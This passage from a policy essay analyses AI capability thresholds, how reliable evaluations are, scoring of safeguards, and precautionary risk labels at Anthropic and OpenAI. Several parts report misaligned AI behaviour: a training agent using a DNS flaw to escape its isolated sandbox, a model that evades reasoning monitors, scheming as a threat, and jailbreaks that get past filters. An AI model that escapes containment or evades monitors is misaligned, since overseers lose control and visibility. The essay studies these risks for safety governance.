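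The upper boundary has also moved. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat it was worried about. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, the earlier text referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic presented the new wording as a clarification. The change seems to be more than that, because a model that saved an expert team a great deal of time without replacing its best specialist could have met the old description but would not meet the new one.

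Some models seem to fall between CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and that its information saved "even experts substantial time". Neither level's description fits this finding, because CB-1 does not mention experts and CB-2 now requires the model to stand in for one.

Anthropic also judged that the later Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it introduced protections in response to both thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post, starts from this mismatch and argues that CB-2 has a built-in bias towards "not crossed", even when companies act in good faith. Nobody can ethically test whether a model can take a new weapon from design to use, so all the evidence is indirect. A company needs evidence about the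 whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to a single step where the model falls short or the evidence is unclear.

The proposed remedy keeps CB-2 as a red line and adds warning levels below it for particular bottlenecks. A company would commit in advance to stronger protections if, for example, a trial showed that people using the model finished a step much faster or needed much less correction from an expert. Partial evidence would count as a reason to act, and the company would have to explain any decision not to. The author admits to lacking the expertise to set the levels, which is the difficult part. Still, the proposal makes a good argument for tying levels to quantities a company can measure, and Anthropic has accepted something similar in another domain. It says in its policy that adding earlier or easier-to-measure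 thresholds for automated research, with less demanding protections, may be sensible. In 2025 it had such a threshold for models able to automate all entry-level AI research work.

Measuring bottlenecks would take considerable effort. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that this successor to Mythos 5 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They were uneasy about the evidence, which came mostly from experts who worked with the model and judged its strategy, ideas and advice. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated task, designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so its score may understate its ability. Supporting three boundaries would require more expert judgements than this, if so few are barely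 enough for one.

### Building levels out of components

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes a more systematic version of the same idea. He wants frontier safety policies, the companies' frameworks, to replace their capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities". These are smaller skills, each of which a model must have before it can take the dangerous action, so he calls them "but for" skills. Arranged in causal order, they run from basic skills to catastrophic ones, and the later ones can act as penultimate red lines. His example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

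This would give a company many levels within one domain, each described fairly concretely. Pistillo also wants companies to write safety cases, at least before further development, before internal use and before outside release. If a company found one of the listed skills and could not show in its safety case that the system was safe anyway, it would have to stop scaling or deploying the model.

Pistillo also wants all developers to use the same list of skills. They would agree on a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, and standards bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, would then refine it. He concedes that nobody understands these skills very well, that they change quickly, that experts may disagree about which skills lead where, and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years. He also concedes that it might be easier to sharpen the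 existing thresholds. He replies that companies could begin with the parts they agree on. Progress in biology suggests that this may not get them far, since the Frontier Model Forum has described an emerging consensus among its members on one core biosafety threshold, but not on the steps leading up to it.

Tests for precursory capabilities are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. If a skill is truly necessary, a model without it cannot do the dangerous task, but a model with it may still lack the other skills or be unable to combine them. Counting skills would not show how close the danger is, because a model with four of five necessary skills could acquire the fifth in the next training run or go years without it.

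There may also be few skills that every route requires. An attacker trying to take over a company's network could start with a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in a server, so skill at writing deceptive emails is useful but not necessary. The same is true of skill at any step that a human accomplice can do. The list works best for a model acting alone, as in scheming, because nobody else can supply a missing skill.

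### Turning scores into a level

Irregular, the company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, derives a model's capability level from its test results, using a method described in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Testers build several tasks at each difficulty level and run the model on each task more than once, because its performance varies. They plot the share of successful attempts at each difficulty as a curve, which usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone, and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate the testers chose in advance, such as 10%.

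Suppose two models attempt tasks at five levels of difficulty, with these success rates:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Model B | 100% | 70% | 30% | 15% | 12% |

With a 10% cutoff, Model A's curve falls below the cutoff between difficulties 4 and 5, while Model B's never does, so Model B gets the top level. With a 50% cutoff, Model A's curve falls below it between 3 and 4, and Model B's between 2 and 3. The choice of cutoff therefore determines which model is rated more dangerous.

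The cutoff should therefore depend on the threat. A low cutoff suits an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, while a high cutoff suits an operation in which a single failure exposes the attacker. Setting the cutoff in advance, as Irregular recommends, at least stops a company from choosing whichever one gives it the more convenient level.

Irregular says that the single number loses information and measures capability, not risk. To assess risk, it works out which combinations of abilities would be enough to carry out a particular threat, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one combination. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to the threat of AI agents attacking large corporate networks by themselves, but one that also has even basic knowledge of exploiting flaws and moving between machines is far more dangerous. This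 method handles threats that can be carried out in several ways better than Pistillo's single line of skills does, but someone has to think of all the combinations.

### How many levels a test can support

A level is useful only if the test can tell it from the next one, and small tests cannot tell many levels apart. Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 tasks and the tasks are independent, so that success on one tells nothing about another. The usual 95% margin of error is

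1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136

or about 14 percentage points either way. The model's true success rate, the one it would show on an endless supply of similar tasks, could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To be reasonably sure that two models scoring around 60% really differ, a tester needs a gap of about 19 points, because both scores are uncertain.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the number of levels. In the table, each level covers an equal band of the scale from 0 to 100%. The table shows how often a 50-task test would put a model in the right band if its true success rate were in the middle of a band near the centre of the scale.

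| Number of levels | Width of each band | Chance of the right level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33 points | 98% |
| 5 | 20 points | 84% |
| 10 | 10 points | 52% |

So a test of this size can comfortably distinguish three levels, or five if a wrong label one time in six is acceptable. With ten levels, the label is right only about half the time. Labels are less reliable for models near a boundary. If the boundary is at 60% and a model's true rate is 65%, the test will place it below the boundary almost one time in five. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, so making ten levels as reliable as the five in the table would take about 200 tasks.

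These figures are optimistic because real tasks are rarely independent. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench problems three times each, for 102 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. If all three attempts at a problem always had the same result, the test would amount to 34 tasks, with a margin of about 10 points. In both cases, the 3-point difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex is well within the margin. Where people do the grading, their disagreements add to the error.

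The longest and most realistic tests usually have the fewest runs. The UK AI Security Institute has a 32-step simulated network attack, which models completed in 3 of 10 runs in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in another. If the true success rate were the same both times, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Compared with 3 completions in 10, even 8 in 10 would miss the conventional cutoff of 0.05, with a probability of 0.07, while 9 in 10 would meet it, at 0.02. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need some 40 to 50 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

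Ten runs are too few to support a boundary between 30% and 60%, so a large p-value does not mean that the two results came from equally capable models. Testers could learn more from the same runs by recording how many of the 32 steps each one completed, since pass/fail scoring treats a failure at step 30 the same as a failure at step 3. The steps would still not count as 32 independent tasks, because a model cannot attempt a later step until it has completed the earlier ones.

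When a level depends on whether a model can finish the attack at all, showing that it can takes much less data, because one genuine completion is proof. Failed runs are much weaker evidence that it cannot. A model that succeeds 10% of the time, the rate Irregular gives as an example of a cutoff, will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. A company that relied on ten runs would then give it the lower level, along with the lighter duties.

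## Separate scores for capability and for safeguards

Adding levels within a domain still means rating the model without its safeguards, although most users can access it only with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. One alternative is to score capability and safeguards separately. A capability score measures what the model could do without safeguards, a safeguard score measures how well the safeguards work, and the residual risk depends on both.

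Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, and that 80% of the attempts would succeed if nothing stopped them. If the safeguards let through 0.5% of attempts, 5 get past and 4 of those succeed. If they let through 20%, 200 get past and 160 succeed. The calculation is

successful misuses = attempts × share let through × success rate when unprotected

and it can reverse the order that capability alone would give.

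| Invented case | Success rate when unprotected | Share let through | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model, strong safeguards | 80% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Strong model, weak safeguards | 80% | 20% | 160 |
| Weaker model, weak safeguards | 40% | 20% | 80 |

The weaker model is half as capable as the strong one, but with poor filters it leads to twenty times as many successful misuses as the strong model does with good filters.

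Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, which no single label can describe. A capability label would be the same for both and hide the difference in safeguards. A risk label could distinguish them, but readers might then think one is a weaker model. Outside reviewers thought Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. They were judging its capabilities, so their conclusion should also hold for Fable 5.1, but it does not show which of the two is easier to misuse.

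The formula assumes that the attempts that get past the safeguards are typical, which they probably aren't. A filter catches clumsy requests most easily, so the requests it misses come disproportionately from skilled people. If a model would succeed in 10% of attempts without safeguards, and its safeguards let through 0.5% of attempts, the formula predicts 0.5 successes per 1,000 attempts. But if the five attempts that get through all come from experts who almost always succeed, the real figure is about five.

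The success rate per attempt can also mislead, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 200 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 5%. The filter is equally good in both cases, so a score for the filter alone would miss most of the protection.

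### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Banks similarly track two kinds of measurement for risks such as fraud and computer failures. Key risk indicators rise as the danger grows, and key control indicators show whether the protections are working. For an AI model, the risk indicator would be a capability result and the control indicator a safeguard result. The developer would set thresholds for the two in pairs, so that when capability reaches one value, the safeguards must reach another.

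The pairs come from a limit on risk. Suppose a company will tolerate at most 10 successful misuses per 1,000 attempts. Dividing 10 by the number per 1,000 that would succeed without safeguards gives the largest share of attempts that the safeguards may let through.

| Success rate when unprotected | Largest share the safeguards may let through |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 100%, so no safeguards needed |
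| 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1.25% |

The requirement tightens gradually as the model improves, which avoids arguments about whether a model is just above or just below High. Choosing the limit still requires an estimate of how much harm each success does, because 10 successes might be tolerable for stolen passwords but not for a pathogen.

The scheme also needs good measurements of the safeguards. If 5 of 1,000 test attacks get through, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%. If none get through, a tester still needs about 600 failed attacks to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. These estimates assume that the test attacks are a fair sample of future ones, but real attackers look for methods that the testers did not try.

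Published methods for scoring safeguards are at an early stage. In a report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum lists ways to test safeguards, including bug bounties and outside red-teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). It says some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to turn the results into estimates of residual risk. These methods cover each control, the controls' combined effect and the security of the surrounding infrastructure.

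Safeguards are harder to score in combination. Two filters that each let through 5% of attempts would together let through 0.25% if their failures were unrelated, leaving 2 successes per 1,000 for the strong model above. If the same trick defeats both, the second filter adds nothing and the model succeeds 40 times per 1,000. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system, because multiplying the results for its parts can make it look twenty times safer than it is.

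Scoring what companies promise is easier than scoring how well their safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and separates risk analysis from risk treatment. Because the study grades written commitments, a company could score well on risk treatment even if anyone could get around its filters.

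### From one scorecard to two reports

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised a regularly updated Scorecard with two ratings in each domain, one for risk before mitigation and one for risk after it. Staff would base the first rating on tests of the most dangerous versions of the model they could make, including ones with extra training for a particular misuse and no protections. They would base the second on the same tests, run on the model with its safety measures in place.

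| Rating in any domain | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| High or Critical before mitigation | OpenAI had to harden its security against theft |
| High or Critical after mitigation | OpenAI could not release the model |
| Critical after mitigation | OpenAI could not develop the model further, except to make it safer |

Tying security to the "before" rating made sense, since a thief would get the model without its filters. The "after" rating was much less useful. AI Lab Watch called this way of checking safeguards "totally inadequate", because safeguards mostly work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, and users can get around them with jailbreaks. A model that refused every question in a biology test would look harmless even if a jailbreak circulating online made it answer all of them.

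The "after" rating also did not reflect some of the best protections. OpenAI suggested that it might bring a model back down to Medium by releasing it only to trusted parties, which could well be effective but would not change the model's test answers. The same is true of closing the accounts of people who misuse a model. To give credit for such measures, OpenAI would have had to depart from its method and lower the rating by judgement.

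In 2025, OpenAI replaced the Scorecard with Capabilities Reports and described its protections in separate Safeguards Reports. Anthropic had already adopted a similar pair of documents, as OpenAI acknowledged. Safeguards no longer lower a model's level, and the Safety Advisory Group decides separately whether they are good enough.

OpenAI staff can now rely on more than refusals to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm. They can claim that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only people who will not misuse the model have access to it. For each safeguard, staff choose a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it must meet. AI Lab Watch accepted the three claims as valid routes to preventing misuse, but was much more worried about the equivalent claims for a misaligned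 model, which could behave well throughout its tests and do something catastrophic later.

OpenAI therefore reports on capability and safeguards separately, but only capability gets a named level. Safeguards get a verdict on whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group can express confidence that they do, ask for more tests, or find that they do not and recommend other conditions. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance would be enough. Staff set a threshold for each safeguard, but they choose it for each release, so outsiders cannot know in advance how strict it will be.

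### What a model must pass on the way to release

In November 2026, OpenAI described staged controls that require a safety review of both the model and its safeguards for each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Checks on the model | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research, in isolation | OpenAI assesses during training how easy the model is to monitor | Sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary cut the model off from the internet; OpenAI monitors all its output |
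| Internal use, outside isolation | Before this stage, tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor, some of them replaying records of staff's coding work | Misuse classifiers set up as in the public product; by default, automatic review of risky coding actions; monitoring of all output |
| Public release | Before this stage, more alignment and safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use | Automated attacks to recheck robustness before release; investigation of suspicious users afterwards |

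A safeguard score therefore applies to a model in a particular setting. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages, so the sandbox no longer protects anyone, however strong it was. Capability also depends on the setting. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and it cites such large research set-ups as one reason for stricter controls before release. A capability score for the public product could be too low for the same model inside the company.

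In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though the company calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI concedes these measures slow its releases.

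The GPT-6.2 models show why each new model needs a fresh safeguard score. OpenAI's system card, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, designates both models Critical in cyber and High in biology and describes their safeguards as the company's strongest yet. OpenAI also reported that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, which thezvi thinks only partly solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra was also Critical in cyber, so a reader could not learn from that designation alone that jailbreak resistance had weakened in GPT-6.2 Astra.

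GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests. The formula multiplies capability and safeguards as separate quantities, but a more capable model can make the same safeguard less effective. If a company measures a monitor on one model and reuses the result for a successor that evades it better, it will underestimate the risk by an unknown amount. This matters in practice because OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing beyond what earlier releases had.

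### How far to trust a safeguard score

A model's measured capability seldom drops, but its safeguards can fail in a day. If someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the share the safeguards let through from 0.5% to 50%, the 4 successes in the first example become 400, even though the model has not changed.

OpenAI's isolation failed in a similar way on 20 September 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training found a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers.

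Any score that OpenAI had given its isolation on 19 September would have been too high, because the flaw already existed even though nobody knew about it yet. Companies can reduce this problem by dating each score and continuing to attack their own protections, as OpenAI does by having its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. Scoring how quickly a company responds would also help. OpenAI's systems now stop the work automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, and a central switch cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

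The fact that safeguards can fail overnight is a better argument against a single risk rating than against separate scores for capability and safeguards. A combined rating would have gone up after the DNS incident, but outsiders could not have told whether the model had become more capable or its isolation had turned out to be weaker than thought, and these call for different responses.

A safeguard score measured on a company's own servers doesn't apply once the model's weights are released, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or account checks, and can train it to stop refusing. In the first example, the share let through rises to 100% and the 4 successes become 800. Further training might also raise the 80% success rate.

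Developers should score each way of releasing a model separately, and give open weights almost no credit for safeguards that a user can remove. OpenAI does part of this. It counts releasing the weights, or letting customers train the model further, among the changes that can make existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports inapplicable, and it assesses the model again if they do. A theft would happen without a new assessment first, so protection against theft should depend on the capability score alone, however good the model's filters are, as OpenAI's 2023 rules rightly required.

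A safeguard score can also become an excuse for releasing a model, because a company can argue much more easily that its protections are adequate than that a well-demonstrated ability is absent. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical, it set out stronger safeguards for the model's release, and it later released both GPT-6.2 models with the same label. This is consistent with the 2025 framework, which allowed development of a Critical model to resume once OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level. But OpenAI wrote the standard, built the protections and judged whether they met it.

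Ignoring safeguards would be worse, because developers would have less reason to improve them and a model behind strict access controls would face the same restrictions as one that anyone can download. A better remedy is to publish both scores alongside the residual risk, and to base some duties, such as security against theft, on capability alone.

Most importantly, someone other than the developer should do the scoring. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified independent auditors would check its Scorecard, but AI Lab Watch says it ignored that promise. The 2025 version provides for outside stress tests of safeguards only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available.

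The four organisations that OpenAI let into its offices in November 2026 may improve on this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

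Critics doubt that the assessors will have enough access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI's own models can access Slack once they are in internal use. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. All four assignments, as ITPro describes them, concern the models' own behaviour. OpenAI would still be mainly responsible for measuring how well the filters hold against people trying to misuse a model, which is the 0.5% in the example.

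## Precautionary and confirmed designations

Tests of a model or its safeguards are often inconclusive, but the developer still has to assign the model a level. When Anthropic and OpenAI cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they have usually chosen the higher level. A designation is confirmed if the evidence shows that the model meets the level, and precautionary if the evidence only fails to show that the model is below it. Both kinds carry the same label, such as "High", and mostly the same duties. The developer normally explains somewhere in the full report which kind it means.

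### Three precautionary labels

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the company's first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic required these protections for models that reach a threshold called CBRN-3, meaning they can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 although it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had examined. Anthropic said it might return to the ordinary ASL-2 protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

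Anthropic had made the choice before it had these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not the model needed them, partly to be ready in time and partly to start finding faults in the protections.

It is unclear whether the step was voluntary. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy requires stronger protections for any model it has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Opus 4 seems to fit that description, which would make the protections compulsory. But Anthropic also presented them as proactive, an example of using "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated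 as if it had, and asked whether this meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. The question is a good one, because a company that promises to do something once a model "reaches" a level can delay doing it by not deciding whether the model has reached that level.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs by itself. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) designates it High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Test results were mixed. The model scored no higher than earlier ones on a set of virology questions, and it beat them on questions about faulty laboratory procedures but scored below the median human expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that the earlier model o3 usually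 got wrong. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that rarely refuses. They saw substantial help for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience, but the High threshold applies to help for novices. They also found that the model gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

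OpenAI chose High anyway because small gains add up. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a company that compares each release only with its predecessor could miss the one that crosses the threshold. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections, although the company could not be sure it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as an example for other developers.

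OpenAI used a more formal process to designate GPT-5.3-Codex High in cyber in February 2026. It studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched a test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. On Cyber Range, which tests complete attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor passed 8. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, and no defenders in the simulated networks tried to interrupt the attack.

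OpenAI did not treat passing all three tests as sufficient proof of High capability, so the tests could rule it out but not confirm it. Even the best possible scores would have led to a precautionary label.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the clearest case of a model moving from a precautionary to a confirmed designation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, it announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

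| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded about Astra | What applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent; a pause on internal work that fell short of these controls |
| 18 August | No change | The strictest security for all work on Astra, and monitoring whenever it used tools; many workloads still paused, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold |
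| 28 August | No change | OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | Safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, during development and before release; some small experimental runs still held back |
| 3 September | Meets Critical | Release to a limited set of organisations first, with monitoring of all tool use and tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

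OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July, but it would have done so without the finding about Astra. Because the two events overlapped, outsiders cannot attribute every delay that summer to the label.

In its September post, OpenAI gave the evidence for the confirmed designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

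Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI has not dated each result, and expert assessments had already contributed to the August finding, so it is hard to tell exactly which evidence was new.

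Even this confirmation involved judgement. One route to Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's exploits of one browser and one operating system, though impressive, are not obviously "many". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, and its attacks worked on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's working exploits are stronger evidence than the failed attempts in Irregular's tests, but careful readers could still disagree about whether OpenAI had shown that Astra reached Critical or only that it very likely had.

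In the same card, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It explains this only after writing that Astra "reaches" Critical in cyber and High in biology, as if the evidence were equally good for both. Astra passed three of the four relevant biology tests. On one of them, it answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and passed only because OpenAI counted 16 refusals as correct, its standard way to avoid underestimating a model. OpenAI suspects that this test and another of the three have become too easy to be informative, and notes that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. It had first given ChatGPT agent a precautionary High more than a year earlier.

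OpenAI's internal duties depended very little on whether the designation was confirmed. Most of them began on 7 August, when the label was still provisional, and OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra met the threshold. The restart depended on whether the protections were ready.

### How sure a developer should be

Whether a precautionary label is justified depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means designating a model that turns out not to be dangerous. Anthropic expected its filters for Opus 4 to block some legitimate questions and add a moderate amount of computing, for example, and a developer may also lose time. Let M be the cost of a miss, which means failing to designate a model that is dangerous. If p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, then

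expected cost of designating = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not designating = p × M

The developer should designate when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards should apply once the probability of danger reaches 1/21, or about 5%. This cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 1% if a miss is a hundred times worse. The harm of a miss should include only what the safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden of the safeguards themselves. If better safeguards raised that figure from ten to twenty times the harm of a false alarm, the cut-off would fall from about 9% to 5%, so a company with effective safeguards should apply them at a lower probability of danger.

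The rule shows why it can be right to apply a label that is probably wrong. Suppose that before testing, a new model has a 10% chance of being truly High. A truly High model always passes the canary tests, and a weaker one passes 30% of the time. Among 100 such models, 10 would be High and pass, while 27 would be weaker and pass, so a model that passes has a 27% chance of being High. It is probably not High, but 27% is far above 5%. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published any for its tests.)

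Some duties are much more burdensome than others, so each should have its own cut-off. The burden of monitoring a model might be a twentieth of the harm from missing a dangerous one, but the burden of halting its development might be a quarter of that harm, which raises the cut-off to 20%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous should then be monitored, but its development should not be halted. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it tightened controls at once and held back large runs while continuing smaller ones.

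The rule depends on accurate estimates, but "cannot rule out" has no agreed probability, so one evaluator might use the phrase for a 1% chance and another for 30%. The company also bears most of F, while other people bear most of M. If a miss is twenty times worse than a false alarm, but the company would suffer only a tenth of the damage from a miss, the cut-off that serves its own interests is 1/3 instead of 1/21. This is a good reason for a regulator or an outside assessor to set the cut-off.

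### Adding evidence status and a review date

One proposal gives each label three parts: the level, the status of the evidence, and a date by which the developer must review the label. Each level would have its own status, because a model can be well above one threshold while it is unclear whether it has reached the next. Here is how some of the labels above might have looked.

| Model and domain | Published designation | With evidence status |
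| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 not ruled out; ASL-4 ruled out |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | High | High not ruled out |
| Astra, cyber, 7 August | None yet | High shown; Critical not ruled out |
| Astra, cyber, 1 September | Critical | Critical shown |
| Astra, biology, 3 September | High | High not ruled out; Critical ruled out |

The right-hand column shows that Astra's High rating in biology and its Critical rating in cyber rest on very different evidence. Developers could produce this column with almost no extra work, since they already include all of this information in their reports.

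The review date is more demanding. On that date, the developer would confirm the level, lower it, or extend the precautionary status and publish what it is waiting for. The dates would differ by domain, because cyber tests can settle a question in weeks, as they did for Astra, while a laboratory trial with human participants takes longer. If nobody did the review, the level should stay in force, because a model does not become less capable while it goes untested. US terrorism alerts, by contrast, lapse on a set date, which makes sense for a threat that may pass.

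A status of either "shown" or "not ruled out" would carry the full duties of the level, unlike an alert threshold, which only triggers closer testing.

### What cancer classification gets right and wrong

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has long classified substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. It places them in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), Group 2A (probably carcinogenic), Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or Group 3 (not classifiable).

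In 2015, the agency put processed meat in Group 1, the same group as tobacco smoking, and many people concluded that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. The agency cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. The evidence was strong in both cases, but the estimated number of deaths from tobacco was about thirty times as high.

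AI labels such as "High" and "Critical" have the opposite fault, because they describe how serious a capability is but not how well the developer has demonstrated it. Readers may therefore take a serious level as a sign of strong evidence, whereas readers of the cancer groups mistake strong evidence for great danger. Replacing AI levels with evidence grades would lead to that second mistake, so a label needs to give both the severity and the strength of the evidence, in words that readers can't confuse. "Probable High" would be a poor choice, because it could mean either that the capability is probably High or that it is slightly below High.

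Assessing hazard and safe intake separately works when both answers appear together. In July 2023, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. On the same day, a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency kept the recommended daily limit at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. People could see that the evidence of a hazard was limited and that ordinary amounts were acceptable.

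The agency's history also supports setting a review date. It classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic in 1991, because of a suspected link with bladder cancer, and moved it to Group 3 only in 2016. Without a required review, a precautionary label on an AI model could outlast the model's commercial life.

### Does a provisional label weaken the duty?

The main objection to marking a label as provisional is that people will take it less seriously. Engineers may put off expensive controls until somebody confirms the level, and managers may call for one more round of tests.

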